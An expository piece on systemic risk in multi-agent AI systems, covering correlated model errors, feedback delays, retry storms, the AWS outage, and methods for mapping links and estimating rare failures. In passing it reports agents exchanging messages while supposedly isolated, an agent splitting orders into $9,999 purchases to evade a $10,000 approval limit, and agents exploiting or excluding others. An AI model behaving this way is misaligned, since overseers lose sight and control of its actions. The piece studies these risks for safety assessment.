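Agents can fail together without exchanging messages. Suppose ten shops each use a purchasing agent, and all ten agents read the same sales forecast. If the forecast shows demand of 80 cases instead of 8, all ten over-order on the same morning and the supplier runs out. The forecast is a common cause, and a shared base model, a copied prompt or a common software tool can have the same effect. Agents also affect one another through a shared market, warehouse or server, because each agent's actions change the conditions for the rest.

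### Why extra agents stop helping

A common defence against error is to ask several agents and average their answers. Suppose n agents estimate next week's demand, each with an error variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

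Only the second term shrinks as the number of agents grows, so the variance of the average never falls below ρσ². The table gives this variance as a share of one agent's variance.

| Correlation | 3 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 19% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |

Shared causes of error also limit the benefit of majority voting. Suppose three agents check each order, the firm follows the majority, and each agent is wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, two or more are wrong in 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ of cases, or about 0.03%. Now suppose a tenth of each agent's errors have a shared cause that misleads all three. In those cases, 0.1% of the total, the majority is always wrong. The remaining errors, 0.9% per agent, are independent and add about 0.02%, so the majority is wrong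 in about 0.12% of cases.

| | Independent errors | A tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| One agent is wrong | 1% | 1% |
| Two or more of three are wrong | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Three or more of five are wrong | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| All three of three are wrong | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Increasing the number of voting agents from three to five makes failures about 30 times rarer if their errors are independent, but prevents less than a fifth of failures if a tenth of errors are shared. With that much sharing, all three agents in the smaller group are wrong together a thousand times as often as they would be with independent errors, even though the correlation between any two agents' errors is only about 0.1.

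### How strongly language models' errors are correlated

Measured correlations are mostly well above 0.1. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates in four data sets. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.73 to 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 when they came from different models. By the variance formula, averaging any number of answers from one model could remove at most 9% to 27% of the variance, and averaging over different models could remove at most 40% to 63%.

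Strong models seem especially likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, in data sets that covered up to 349 models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), language models judged which of two answers was better. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as different versions of Google's Gemini (0.40). The average was only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker, openly available one. The experiment doesn't identify the cause. One possibility is that strong models get only the hardest or most misleading questions wrong, and those questions mislead other strong models too.

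If a shared cause like the one above gave the three voting agents' failures a correlation of 0.42, their vote would fail in about 0.43% of cases. That is still below a single agent's 1% failure rate, but about 14 times the rate calculated for independent agents.

Correlation also limits large groups. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images and estimated that together they were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. The correlation was 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 between models from different families. If every pair had a correlation of 0.53, averaging the 17 models' outputs would reduce variance only as much as 1.8 independent models would.

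Models that are wrong on the same question tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they did so 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. If errors were independent, a majority vote among 15 models would be right 98% of the time even if each model were right only 75% of the time.

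Some correlation between forecasters' errors is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough.

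The average correlation between pairs of models is not enough to assess tail risk, because it doesn't determine how often all the models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions, and all 15 were wrong on 16 of them, or 3.3%. A standard formula based on the average pairwise correlation of 0.46 predicted 0.11%. Part of this thirtyfold gap comes from using the correlation between models' right-or-wrong scores in a formula designed for the correlation between their underlying tendencies to fail, which is higher. Some of the 16 questions may also have faulty answer keys. On a harder set of 200 questions, the gap was sixfold.

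These studies measure errors that occur in several percent of cases or more, so they don't show what fraction of much rarer failures several agents would share. They also don't show that redundancy is useless. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a majority vote among three agent-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

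### When the environment reacts

Suppose ten purchasing agents buy the same product from seller A or seller B. Each seller charges $10 plus $1 for every agent that orders from it that day. The agents see only yesterday's prices. Each agent orders from the seller that was cheaper yesterday and pays today's price.

| Day | Agents at A | Agents at B | Price at A | Price at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | $14 | $16 |
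| 2 | 10 | 0 | $20 | $10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | $10 | $20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | $20 | $10 |

From day 2 on, every agent pays $20, although an even split would cost each of them $15. Moving one agent from B to A on day 2 would have made the prices equal, but six moved because all the agents followed the same rule and read the same prices.

If the ten agents belonged to ten different firms, no firm could stop the swings by changing only its own agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that interactions between organisations' agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

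In the example, a high price drives buyers away, so the loop overshoots but keeps reversing. A market can crash when the reaction adds to the original movement. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. According to the joint report of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, an investment fund had started an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures. The program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The futures price stopped falling after an exchange safeguard halted trading for five seconds. Researchers have since disputed how much of the crash the program caused.

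### Language-model agents with a shared server

Experiments have found overuse of a shared resource among language-model agents as well. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, let five agents share a server that could supply 20 units of computing power per round. Each agent asked for between 2 and 8 units without talking to the others. If the requests added up to more than 20, the server cut every agent's share:

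amount received = request × (20/total requests)²

If all five agents ask for 4 units, each gets 4. If one agent raises its request to 8, it gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, each gets only 2, and half the server's capacity is wasted. Within the permitted range, an agent always gets more by asking for more, whatever the others do.

Huang and colleagues tried three prompts. One put the agent's own task first, another put avoiding overload first, and the last gave both goals without ranking them. After each round, the agents received a report on the allocations and cuts. Overload was worst when agents put their own tasks first, but it persisted with all three prompts.

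The selfish agents overloaded the server, as expected from the payoffs. It is more informative that agents prompted to put avoiding overload first also failed, because they had the right goal but no way to agree on who should cut back. Each setting ran for only five rounds and three repetitions, so the experiment shows that such overload can happen but gives little idea of how often it would.

In another of their experiments, three agents, A, B and C, queued for one graphics processor. Each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. Processor time was cheap for only 20 hours, after which no agent could afford its second stage. An agent that had just finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A moved C to the front after finishing its first stage. It never moved B. C often moved A to the front in return. When moving another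 agent was free, A and C tended to take all 20 cheap hours, and B could not finish.

Huang and colleagues describe this as monopolization, but the alliance completed two jobs, and under the experiment's rules the original queue would have completed none. The three first stages would have taken 18 hours, and the remaining two hours would have been too short for any agent's second stage. The experiment is evidence that agents can form alliances that shut out a third party, but this alliance didn't reduce total output.

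### Overload that outlasts its cause

Some systems stay overloaded after the original problem is gone, which engineers call a metastable failure. A common form is the retry storm, in which programs repeat unanswered requests and the repeats keep the system too busy to answer.

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a minute and works through them in order of arrival. Agents normally send it 80 new tasks a minute, so it has capacity to spare. If an agent gets no answer within two minutes, it sends the task again and ignores any late answer to the first request.

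If the server stops for one minute, 80 requests pile up. Every agent waits less than two minutes, and the spare capacity clears the queue in four minutes.

If the server stops for five minutes, 400 tasks are waiting when it restarts, and repeats have brought the queue to 720 requests. The server starts with the oldest requests, which the agents have already abandoned, so its answers are useless. The agents resend the 400 waiting tasks every two minutes, which adds 200 requests a minute to the 80 new ones. The server handles only 100 of these 280 requests a minute, so the queue keeps growing even though the server is working normally again. The overload continues until someone empties the queue or stops the agents from sending.

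A tester who interrupted the server for one minute would conclude that it recovers on its own, and would not learn that it never recovers from a longer interruption.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

A large outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) combined a common cause, a late action and an overload that continued after its trigger was gone. It started in DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the error also disabled the messaging service Signal for hours.

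AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the programs that maintain the database's internet address records. One program, the Planner, regularly produces a plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently write the latest plan into the records, so that the system keeps working if one copy fails.

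An Enactor checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main regional address, another Enactor had written a much newer plan there. The slow Enactor's check was out of date, so it overwrote the new plan with its old one. The faster Enactor then ran a routine clean-up that deleted very old plans, including the one now in use. The deletion emptied the address record and left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair.

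The delay triggered the failure only because the design had a hidden flaw. A second check just before writing would probably have prevented the overwrite. The redundant copies protected against one of them failing, but two working copies caused the outage by changing the same record.

The other services then failed in this order:

| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty. Launches of new virtual servers on AWS's EC2 service start to fail. |
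| 11:51 pm | Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, starts to return errors. |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the address records, but the system that manages EC2's physical machines is soon overwhelmed by its backlog. |
| 5:28 am | EC2 launches begin to work again, but a backlog of network settings builds up. |
| 5:30 am | Load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, start to drop connections. |
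| 7:04 am | Load-balancer failures take servers away from Lambda, which runs short of capacity. |
| 2:20 pm | The disruption ends. |

Engineers removed the original fault in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours. The overload at 2:25 am closely resembled the retry storm in the example. A physical machine can host new virtual servers only if it has a lease, a kind of registration that must be renewed regularly. Many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the management system tried to renew so many leases at once that its attempts timed out and went back in the queue. It made no progress until engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system at 4:14 am, which cleared the queues.

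Late feedback caused the load balancers' problem. Their health checks tested new servers before the network settings had arrived, so the load balancers repeatedly took working servers out of service and put them back when they passed a later check. This repeated switching slowed the health checks and triggered an automatic safeguard that removed more capacity. Engineers switched off the safeguard at 9:36 am.

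All of these programs were conventional automation rather than AI agents, so the outage is evidence about delay and coupling but not about language models.

### Risk that a larger fleet cannot dilute

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, combine common causes and spreading failures in one framework. They work at the Federal Reserve but present the paper as preliminary and the views as their own. They consider a fleet of agents that run on the same base model. With probability p, a shared shock such as a faulty model update adds a loss of M to every agent. Each agent also has independent losses that average μ. In a very large fleet the independent losses average out, so the average loss per agent is M + μ when the shock occurs and μ when it doesn't. If p is no larger than α, then

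AV@R_α = Mp/α + μ

In the paper's example, a shock with a 3% probability (p) adds a loss of 1 (M) to a baseline loss of 0.15 (μ). The expected loss is 0.18, but the AV@R at α = 5%, which is the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes, is 0.75. The shock occurs in three-fifths of those outcomes, where the loss is 1.15, and the loss in the other two-fifths is 0.15. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave an AV@R of 0.752.

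This floor follows from the assumption that the shock hits every agent, so an operator can't use the theorem to determine how high the floor is for a real fleet. That height depends on p and M. Nagaraj and Lee describe all their numbers as illustrative and say that estimating real ones is an unsolved problem.

The framework also includes a coupling graph that shows which agents can affect which others, for instance through shared passwords or tools. As with false claims, outbreaks have a threshold. If each compromised agent compromises b others on average and b is above 1, an outbreak in a large random network can reach a share S of the fleet, where

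S = 1 − e^(−bS)

S is 31% for b = 1.2 and 80% for b = 2. An audit that covers only the technical links can miss the danger. If those links give b = 0.8 and persuasive messages between agents add 0.4, the total is 1.2, which is above 1.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that detection doesn't lower the floor for harm that can't be undone. They assume in their model that detection always comes after the action. Requiring a person to approve a transfer before it goes out counts as prevention in their terms, so the conclusion doesn't mean that human review is useless.

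Agents with different models and no shared shock can still create a common risk by imitating each other. Suppose imitation adds a fraction λ of the other agents' average loss to each agent's own loss. The average loss is then μ/(1 − λ), where μ is the average loss without imitation. If μ is 0.15 and λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 in a crisis that occurs 3% of the time, the average loss rises from 0.167 to 0.375. The expected loss is 0.173, while the average loss in the worst 5% of cases (the 5% AV@R) is 0.292.

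No experiment has yet measured λ in a crisis, so it is unknown whether real agents imitate each other more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee cite a herding experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), in which language models relied on their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. That suggests λ is low in ordinary conditions.

A hidden common cause, a spreading failure and mutual imitation all make agents' losses rise together, so an operator may not be able to identify the mechanism from records of past losses. To distinguish them, the operator would have to change which agents can reach one another, or how strongly agents respond to one another, and measure how losses change.

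## Finding the links and delays that matter

An assessor has to know which links between agents exist before changing them and measuring the effect. A good first step is an inventory that lists, for each pair of agents, what passes between them, how long it takes to arrive, how strongly the receiver reacts, and which resources, models and permissions the two agents share.

### An inventory for the four purchasing agents

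The reactions in this table are those of the overreacting rule in the worked Beer Game example, which ignores beer already on order.

| Link | What passes | Receiver's reaction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm to its supplier | Orders | Orders 2 extra cases for each extra case requested | 1 week |
| Each firm to its customer | Beer | Orders 1 extra case a week for each case missing | 2 weeks or more |
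| All six pairs of agents | Nothing, but they share a model and a prompt | May make the same mistake in the same situation | None |

Only three of the six pairs of agents trade with each other. The retailer's and factory's agents exchange nothing, but a flaw in the shared model could affect both on the same day. All four agents can also order any quantity without approval.

Adding the delays along the links in a loop gives its total delay. A retailer normally receives beer three weeks after ordering it. If the wholesaler has run out, the retailer waits six weeks. The wait grows to nine weeks if the distributor is also out, and to twelve if the factory has to brew the beer. The inventory of links should therefore give a range for each delay, including the delay when stocks are low.

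Language-model agents can also influence one another in less visible ways. *CASPIAN* (2026), a method for detecting attacks that spread between agents, checks four channels: messages, shared memory, tools and task execution. Four agents form 12 pairs when direction counts, so an assessor who checks every channel has 48 possible links to examine. With 20 agents there are 1,520, so in practice the assessor has to concentrate on some of them.

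Five methods help to fill in the inventory:

| Method | What it needs | What it yields | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | People who know the process | Ways in which harm could arise | Their probability, and hazards nobody thought of |
| System map | A list of agents and links | Feedback loops and shared dependencies | Undeclared links |
| Changing an output | A test copy of the system | The gain of a link | Effects through anything the test holds fixed |
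| Adding delay | A test copy with adjustable timing | The delay at which swings persist | Delays that change with the load, unless the test copies them |
| Removing a link | A test copy and a score for results | Links that affect the score | Backup links and rarely used ones |

### Hazard analysis

Traditional safety methods, such as failure mode and effects analysis, ask how each component could break. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) contrasts them with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which builds on the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's view that most accidents in complex software systems start with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes four stages, which would look like this for the wholesaler's agent:

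1. Losses and hazards: the firm could pay for beer it can't sell, because it has ordered far more than it needs.
2. Control structure: the agent controls the stock by placing orders, and it gets feedback from stock reports.
3. Unsafe control actions: the agent orders beer to fill a gap that its earlier orders already cover.
4. Loss scenarios: the reports leave out beer on order, so the agent sees the same gap for three weeks and fills it three times.

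The analysis finds the fault without assuming that anything is broken. It doesn't determine how often the fault would occur or whether adding the missing data to the reports would help. In the Beer Game experiments, adding missing data often didn't help.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, adapt risk analysis to groups of language-model agents. Their report for Australia's Gradient Institute lists six failure modes:

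- An unreliable agent's errors cascade.
- Agents misunderstand one another.
- Agents built on similar models fail together.
- Agents adopt a mistaken view because others hold it.
- Agents misjudge what others know or will do.
- Agents pursue conflicting goals.

Late feedback isn't a category of its own, so an assessor who uses the list as a checklist should add it.

One of their invented examples shows why a list of messages between agents isn't enough to find the links that matter. A retailer's forecasting agent predicts that demand for old games consoles will rise by 300%. The inventory agent orders huge quantities on the assumption that prices will stay the same, while the pricing agent raises them by 250%. Customers stop buying just as the consoles arrive. The inventory and pricing agents never exchanged a message, but each changed the conditions that the other's decision depended on.

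In another example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" in a chart as "105K", and the purchasing, production and logistics agents all act on the error. To analyse this risk, Reid and colleagues would test the forecasting agent on charts in many styles, then plant the error in an isolated simulation and add up the costs at every later stage. They would also time how long a manager takes to trace the problem back to the chart. The inventory of links and delays should include that time, because the other agents keep acting on the error until the manager finds it.

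Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simple simulations to realistic tests in isolation, then to a small pilot and finally to full deployment with monitoring. They warn that the extra human supervision in a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once people step back. They also suggest multiplying the failure rate observed in simulation by a safety factor to account for the simulation's simplifications, with a larger factor for less realistic simulations. This doesn't help when a simulation shows no failures, because the adjusted rate is still zero.

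### System maps

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) offers a standard way to draw such systems. The notation, called Agentology, has two kinds of diagram.

A structure diagram shows who interacts with whom. It uses different symbols for people, agents that behave predictably, and those that behave probabilistically. Different types of line represent passing on information, two-way communication, and coordination through a change in the environment. The last type would connect the inventory and pricing agents in the console example.

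In a process diagram, solid arrows lead from earlier processes to later ones. Dashed arrows show feedback from a later process to an earlier one, and each is marked as reinforcing or inhibiting. For the purchasing agents, an inhibiting arrow would run from "delivery arrives" back to "agent orders more", and a reinforcing arrow would run from "supplier runs out" to the same box.

Darius and colleagues judge which structures are dangerous using a classification by the computer scientist Jochen Fromm. Under this scheme, a system is usually stable if it has both reinforcing and inhibiting feedback, and unstable if it has only one kind.

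That is a poor rule for systems with delays. A thermostat and the ten buyers who went to whichever seller was cheaper yesterday both have only inhibiting feedback, but the thermostat works well, while the buyers swung between the two sellers forever. The difference is how strongly the agents react (the gain) and how late (the delay). The notation has no symbols for gain or delay, but it allows a written description on every element, so an assessor can add both to each arrow.

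Darius and colleagues used the diagrams to work through imagined scenarios, including an electricity grid with AI agents at several levels. They didn't test whether people who draw such diagrams find more risks than people who don't.

### Changing one agent's output

The most direct way to measure a link's strength is to change one agent's message and measure the average effect over many runs, as in the test described for networks.

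A test can give a completely different result depending on what the tester holds fixed. *EDGE* (2026), a method for tracing errors to their source, corrects one step in a recorded run and replays the rest with every tool output unchanged. Any later change must then come from the agents' reasoning, which is useful for finding which errors caused others. However, a purchasing agent usually gets its stock figures from a tool, so this replay would miss any effect that reaches the agent through those figures.

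In the worked example, 8 extra cases in the retailer's order led the wholesaler's agent to order 16 extra, half of them to refill its stock. If a tester freezes the stock reading at 12, the same agent orders only 8 extra. The measured gain is 1 instead of 2, so the tester would wrongly conclude that the disturbance doesn't grow along the chain.

*MACIE* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It overrides one agent's actions and uses a model learned from data to predict how the other agents and the environment would respond. This captures effects through the environment and avoids many real runs. The results depend on the model's accuracy, which is likely to be lowest for situations that rarely appear in the data.

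Measuring reactions matters because an agent may ignore much of what it receives. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, distinguish between the agents whose messages another agent can see and those that actually influence it. In their model, each source j has a score sⱼ that combines how much the reader sees of it and how central it is in the network. Its share of the influence is

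shareⱼ = sⱼ^(1/β) / Σₖ sₖ^(1/β)

A small β means that the reader concentrates on a few sources. Suppose an agent reads three others, with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

| β | Top source | Middle source | Bottom source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 39% | 33% | 29% |

A map of who reads whom looks the same in all three rows, but the agent in the first row mostly follows one source, so that source's errors matter far more than the others'. In their experiments, the team set β by choosing which messages each agent saw, so the results show how narrow attention affects a group but don't measure how narrow a model's attention naturally is.

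To separate agents' influence on each other from agreement that comes from a shared model, *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) compares a normal run with one in which the same agents answer the same question without communicating. If two agents are both wrong in 4% of cases when isolated and 7% when connected, communication accounts for the three-point increase. The 4% that occurs without communication includes mistakes that more independent models might avoid.

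### Adding artificial delay

A tester can find out how close a system is to sustained swings by disturbing it once, letting it settle, and repeating this with a longer delay each time. Suppose that agents in the turn-based model from the discussion of networks correct half of the gap they see in each round. The table shows how quickly a disturbance eventually shrinks or grows.

| Age of the information (rounds) | Change in the disturbance per round |
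|---|---|
| 0 | −50% |
| 1 | −29% |
| 2 | −6% |
| 3 | +2% |

Recovery slows before the system becomes unstable, which gives the tester a warning. If deliveries are one round late today, the tester can see that one more round of delay would leave hardly any margin. But the test has to run long enough, because when information is three rounds old, a disturbance takes about 29 rounds to double. The problem would barely show in a 25-week Beer Game.

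No published experiment on language-model agents has exactly this design, but two come close. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that records every message, tool call and model call, and can delay, drop or corrupt them at chosen points. The researchers ran 30 programming tasks five times each, with and without a one-second delay early in the work, and divided the extra running time by the length of the delay.

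In a simple system with one planner and one coder, delaying the message between them by a second lengthened the run by about 1.3 seconds on average. In ChatDev, a more complex system, a delayed message between agents lengthened the run by 59 seconds on average, although the median was 6.6 seconds.

Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret this as a small delay that cascades through many later steps, but chance could also explain much of it. ChatDev's agents hold a different conversation in each run, so running times vary even without a delay, and the paper doesn't report by how much. If two sets of undelayed runs differed by an average of one minute by chance, the same calculation would give an amplification of 60. Comparing undelayed runs with one another would show how much of the effect chance could explain. The experiment also measured only running time, so it doesn't show whether the delay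 made the agents' decisions swing.

*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) measured how delay affects agents' decisions to cooperate. Two agents played a one-minute game in which each could choose every second whether to cooperate with the other or exploit it. Each choice took effect after a delay of 0 to 20 seconds, with ten trials per delay. Cooperation fell sharply at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20.

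They attribute the fall to the lack of immediate punishment, which makes exploitation more attractive. In one trial, an agent took the other agent's slow response as a sign of patience and exploited that agent again. They argue that at longer delays, retaliation comes so late that fewer rounds of mutual exploitation start.

The recovery may be partly due to the short trials. With a delay of 20 seconds, any retaliation would reach an agent 40 seconds after it exploits the other, so there is time for only one such exchange in a minute. Even so, the result is a reason to test a range of delays, because testing only 0 and 20 seconds would have missed the worst case.

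### Removing one link at a time

A tester can also block a link and measure how much the results change. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, do this for every link in a network while keeping the agents, prompts and other links the same. If Q is the score for the task, the effect of link e is

Δₑ = Q(all links) − Q(all links except e)

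Li and colleagues also run each version five times and check whether the answers become less consistent without the link. This requires many runs in large systems. Twenty agents that all read one another have 380 links, so a single task would need 1,905 runs. The researchers therefore train a second model to predict which links matter in a new network.

The method is designed to cut costs by removing links that don't help, so a risk assessor would have to change it. It sets every negative Δₑ to zero, which discards evidence that a link does harm. It would also tend to classify a rarely used safety link as useless. If the wholesaler's agent warns the others about a shortage once in 1,000 runs, blocking that warning will almost never change the result of five runs.

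Backup links cause a similar problem. If an agent receives the same false forecast from two sources, blocking only one has no effect, so both look harmless. The tester would have to block both at once to see their effect.

Niu and colleagues describe fixed communication budgets, under which blocking one link also strengthens the others. In a supply chain, removing the orders would stop the business. A better test replaces them with a steady 4 cases a week, which removes the variation but keeps beer shipping.

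Some researchers test for influence by removing whole agents. In *Agents that Matter* (2026), removing the agent that ranked highest in such a test improved success in 83% of the settings, by 6.4 percentage points on average, so an influential agent can make a system worse. Removing more agents eventually worsened results in every setting.

### Can the structure be known in advance?

All five methods start from links that someone knows about or suspects. In August 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported for the evaluation organisation METR that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been exchanging messages (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A map based on the intended design would have omitted those links.

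Even the declared structure may exist only for the duration of a task. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists systems that choose their agents anew for each question or generate a new network for each task. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes one that creates links based on the agents' profiles, the available tools and the task. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) lists dependency mapping as an open research problem and notes that some interactions may not appear until the system is running.

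Agents can also create new links by adapting to one another. In another invented example from Reid and colleagues, one agent tries to keep shelves full while another tries to save cash. The second agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. A map drawn on the first day wouldn't show that the approval limit now affects the size of every order. Changing an agent's prompt or giving it a new tool can have similar effects, and Reid and colleagues advise treating the changed agent as a different one.

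Despite this uncertainty, an assessor can still make a useful inventory by listing the links that agents are able to form instead of predicting which ones they will use. In both the delay model and the spreading model, adding a link of fixed strength never moves the threshold for trouble in a safer direction. An assessor can therefore test the case in which every listed link is active, without trying every combination.

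In the delay model, limiting each agent's total link strength guarantees stability up to a certain delay, even if nobody knows where the links will be. The guarantee covers only the risk of growing swings. It also depends on enforcing the limit, because the calculation doesn't cover an agent that finds an unlisted channel.

The approach is much weaker when other organisations run some of the agents, because Reid and colleagues' techniques assume that one organisation controls them all. In a real beer chain, the retailer can't see the wholesaler's prompt, block its messages or find out which model it uses. The retailer can vary its own orders slightly and measure how deliveries respond, which shows the combined reaction of everyone upstream. But small changes in normal times won't reveal how those agents react in a shortage, and a change large enough to reveal this could cause a shortage.

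## Estimating rare failures from test runs

An inventory of links shows how a system could fail. To learn how often it fails, an assessor has to run the system many times and count the failures, but that count is usually zero when failures are rare.

### What a clean test shows

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the largest p for which this chance is still at least 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3,

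upper bound ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

A system with a failure rate above the bound would complete such a test without a failure less than 5% of the time, but this does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need about 47,000 runs in total to bring the bound down to one in 10,000.

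Long and colleagues ran the Beer Game 30 times with each model, so a failure that never appeared in those games could still occur in one game in ten. System B costs 1,090 instead of 90 in 1% of runs, and there is a 74% chance that 30 runs would include no expensive one. A test with no failures also gives no information about how much a failure would cost.

A few test runs of a chatbot can miss failures that appear over many runs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When they took only the most likely answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

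### Runs that count for less

The 3/n bound requires independent runs under the conditions of actual use. Suppose a tester runs 100 randomly chosen demand scenarios 30 times each and sees no failure. For 3,000 runs, the formula gives a bound of 0.1%. But if the system always fails in certain scenarios and never in others, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 3%. If the system fails in only 10% of runs of the dangerous scenarios, the bound is about 0.3%. Drawing a new scenario for each of the 3,000 runs would give the 0.1% bound.

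Even a change of wording can act as a new scenario. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the tested models. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rephrasing. The first estimate is too low to check by ordinary sampling, and a tester who used only the original wording would probably have seen no harmful answers in a million runs.

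Test runs that use the same model share its weaknesses, and a record without failures may not hold after the model is updated. Runs in the same simulator also miss any failure caused by something the simulator leaves out. If there is a 1% chance that it leaves out something that makes the real system fail once in 100 runs, that possibility alone adds one in 10,000 to the expected failure rate, and more simulated runs can't reduce that amount.

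### Tests that end too early

Some failures take longer to develop than a test lasts. In the Beer Game, a retailer may wait twelve weeks for beer if every supplier has run out. If an ordering mistake caused a large loss twelve weeks later, a thousand twelve-week tests could all end before the loss appeared, even if the agents made the mistake in every test.

In a 25-week test, only mistakes from the first 13 weeks have time to cause a visible loss. A thousand tests without a loss therefore provide only 13,000 informative weeks out of 25,000. Over a year of operation, the upper bound on the chance of such a loss is about 1.2%, roughly twice the bound calculated from all 25,000 weeks.

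Short tests also contain too many calm weeks, because each one starts with normal stocks and no backlog. A test should last several times as long as the slowest feedback loop takes when supplies are short. The most expensive 25-week game in the human data looked unremarkable at week 20, so stopping then would have missed its high final cost.

### Restarting from near-failures

With plain sampling, most test runs are uneventful. A tester would need about 100 billion runs to estimate a probability of one in a billion with a typical error of 10%, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026).

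Multilevel splitting reduces the number by concentrating on runs that are already going badly. The tester chooses a score S that rises as a run gets closer to failure, and a series of levels L₁, L₂, …, L_K, the last of which is the failure itself. The failure probability is then a product of larger probabilities:

P(failure) = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ L_K | S ≥ L_(K−1))

In the Beer Game, the score could be the largest backlog so far, with levels at 50, 100, 200 and 400 cases. The tester starts 1,000 games, and 100 of them reach a backlog of 50. When each of these games reaches that level, the tester saves its complete state, including stocks, orders in transit and the agents' prompts, and runs ten copies from that state. The copies diverge because the agents' outputs are partly random. If a tenth of the runs reach the next level at each of the four stages, the estimated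 failure probability is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

With 1,000 runs per stage, the relative error is about √(4 × 0.9/100), or 19%, provided the restarted runs are effectively independent. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 runs for the same accuracy, compared with 4,000 here.

Splitting depends on how the score is defined. In the worked example with one oversized order, the weekly cost of the chain fell from $24 to $18 before rising to $92. A score based on current cost would have rated that run as unusually safe in week 3, and splitting would have discarded it. In a system with delays, the score has to include orders and deliveries that are still on their way. Splitting also works poorly for sudden failures, such as an agent that reads 10.5K as 105K, because the run doesn't pass through any intermediate levels. The estimate would then be too low, and the error would not be visible in the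 results.

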